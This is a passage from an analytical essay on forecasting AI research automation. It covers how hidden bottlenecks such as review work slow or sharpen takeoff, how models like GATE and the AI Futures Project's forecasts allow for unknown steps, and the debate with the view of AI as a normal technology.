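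| 3 months | 6 months | 14.5 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 6 months | Never | 19.5 months |
| Never | Never | 24 months |

While both steps remain, research goes at half the expected pace, so each month adds half a month to the forecast. With one step left, each month adds a third of a month. A laboratory that clears one hidden step within six months and the other within a year loses at most five months in this example. How long a step takes to clear matters about as much as its size, but time studies can only measure the size.

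The example assumes that hidden work stays in proportion to the research. If each round of automation created review or debugging work faster than the laboratory could finish it, the delay would keep growing.

### A slow phase and then a jump

Hidden bottlenecks can also make takeoff more sudden, as in the earlier Amdahl's law example, where the last fifth of a job was automated late. Hidden work makes the slow phase even slower. Suppose machines can do 90 per cent of a job, starting at ten times human speed and doubling in speed every year. People do the remaining 10 per cent, plus hidden work equal to another 10 per cent, until machines take over all of the people's work at once.

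| Machines take over the rest after | Research speed just before | Just after | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.1 times | 18 times | 4-fold |
| 3 years | 4.7 times | 73 times | 15-fold |
| 5 years | 4.9 times | 291 times | 59-fold |

Before the five-year jump, research speed would have crept up only from 3.4 times the original to 4.9.

The jump disappears if the constraints are removed one at a time. If machines took over half of the people's remaining work each year, research speed would roughly double every year and reach about 100 times the original in year five. The jump is also smaller if some work can never go faster. If people or physical processes still took 1 per cent of the original time, the five-year jump would be to about 75 times the original speed instead of 291 times.

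The translation firm that Infante describes follows a similar path. Correcting the machine's output starts to save money once the machine gets a little over 35 per cent of sentences right, and saves about a fifth of the cost at 50 per cent, long before the firm can stop checking. Infante adds that real tasks vary in difficulty and in the cost of mistakes, which would make some of the final drop in labour more gradual.

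Some constraints in AI research could plausibly be relaxed at the same time, because they share a cause. Companies review agents' code, watch their experiments and restrict their access partly because they don't trust the agents. If a company found good reason to trust its agents, or decided to take the risk, it could relax all three constraints within weeks. Training runs that take months would not get shorter at the same time, so a jump as large as the ones in the table is unlikely.

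Hidden bottlenecks can therefore lengthen takeoff, measured as the time from AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks to AI that can do them all, because that time includes the slow phase. They can also make progress in the final stretch more abrupt. A forecaster who moves every date back by two years would miss both effects, and so might a government that planned to act once it saw research speeding up.

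### How published forecasts allow for unknown steps

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* divides forecasters into two camps. One expects steady progress followed by an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, as in *AI 2027*. The other expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven more by chips and robots, as in Epoch AI's GATE model. Both camps list some bottlenecks but allow differently for the ones they haven't thought of.

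Davidson's 2023 model accounts for tasks known to be hard through a parameter for the gap in size between the training run needed to automate 20 per cent of tasks and the one needed to automate all of them. A forecaster who expects the last tasks to be unusually hard can widen that gap. A step missing from the list of tasks doesn't affect the forecast unless the forecaster deliberately widens the gap.

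*GATE* has more settings for bottlenecks. Users choose how strongly tasks complement each other, how costly it is to build up capital quickly, and how much computing power full automation would take. They can add an input that can't grow, such as land. They can make investors unsure how much computing power automation will need, so that they invest more cautiously. But the list of tasks is fixed, though *GATE* acknowledges that new ones could appear as automation proceeds. The model therefore leaves out work that exists only because of automation, such as checking AI's output. A user could imitate the effect of this work by making tasks stronger complements, but would have to guess how much stronger.

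Forecasters at the AI Futures Project run the model and then adjust the result by their own judgement. In August 2026 Eli Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead cut the chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 from the model's 70 per cent to 60. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Halstead also allowed for unknown steps that have to happen in order. In a random quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

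This is the most explicit allowance for hidden bottlenecks in any of these forecasts, but it is small. It would lengthen a two-month takeoff to six months in one simulation out of four, and it would never affect a takeoff that already took a year. A 25% chance that the model has left out some step looks too low, since the group had just found one. The figure is easier to defend as the chance that a missing step adds months to a very fast takeoff, because a laboratory might get through most such steps quickly.

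Other assumptions can matter far more than this margin. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the model had 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially.

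The group has since added a simpler method, which shows that on a fast exponential trend, a bottleneck that slows the trend causes a much longer delay than one that raises the requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the forecasts, estimated in August that AI made engineers at AI companies twice as fast at coding. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles every five months and that an automated coder arrives when engineers are 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of around May 2028. If a hidden step doubled the requirement to 40 times, the date would move by only five months. If it slowed the doubling time to ten months, the wait would double to 42 months.

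Extrapolating a trend already includes some hidden bottlenecks. If review has been slowing engineers down, their measured speed-up reflects that. Halstead made the same point about the unreliability of current agents. Extrapolation fails only when a bottleneck gets worse or a new one appears.

### A year of revisions

So far, the AI Futures Project's largest surprises in 2026 have been in the direction of faster progress.

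| Date | What the group reported |
|---|---|
| February | AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* |
| April | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August | The pace was 70–90% of that in *AI 2027*, and median dates were slightly earlier |
| November | A superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 |

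The February figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the April dates come from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The November forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is for a more advanced milestone than the automated coder. That milestone is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. All of these forecasts since August assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

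METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model-based forecast.

Lifland's margin shows how hard such adjustments are to get right. For an older model, he moved his median date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. By November he expected something more advanced than a superhuman coder to arrive in 2027. Unknown factors can also speed progress up, so a margin that only adds time will sometimes make a forecast worse.

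The November forecast may have changed too much. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers many more chips as AI made them more productive, so AI labour may explain less of the acceleration than METR thinks. He also doubts the large speed-ups that staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff about a similar trade-off, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to keep the latest models. Tadepalli takes this to imply a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

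That figure is probably too low, because the alternative in OpenAI's question was GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than no AI. But asking what people would give up is a better way to find hidden bottlenecks than asking how much faster they feel. A researcher who codes ten times as fast but spends the week waiting for chips would not give up many chips to keep the coding agent.

Tadepalli's other objection is that once AI research is automated, even superhuman AI researchers might need data from fields outside AI before their models could match experts there. Collecting that data could take a long time. METR's study measured progress inside one company, so it can't show how serious this bottleneck would be.

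### If adoption takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give unknown bottlenecks the largest role. They argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. In slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, such as language models; the development of products built on it; early use; and much slower adaptation by people and organisations. Tests of models measure only the first stage, while hidden bottlenecks mostly arise in the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor include no parameter or margin for these bottlenecks because they treat slow adaptation as the normal case.

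Radiology, driving and telephone switching all fit this view, and so do the GDP figures so far. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, accepts that organisations adopt technology slowly and that benchmarks can be misleading. It objects to the word "normal" because AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention did. Even if it does, the change could take decades, so the objection changes the forecast little.

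A more serious challenge is that AI companies might automate their own research without waiting for anyone else to adapt. The debate therefore depends on whether they can build AGI (AI with general human-level ability) without years of experience from real workplaces. *Lab vs. Life* raises this question in its subtitle, "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" If they can't, slow adoption would hold them back too, and Tadepalli's missing data would be one example.

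In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). But Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle position is hard to find. The three cases suggest that a forecaster can take different positions for different settings. Delays of years or decades are a sensible starting point for hospitals, roads and most large organisations. Delays of months to a few years are more plausible for research inside an AI company, where the staff build their own tools and the product is a better model, with a real chance of a sharp rise afterwards.
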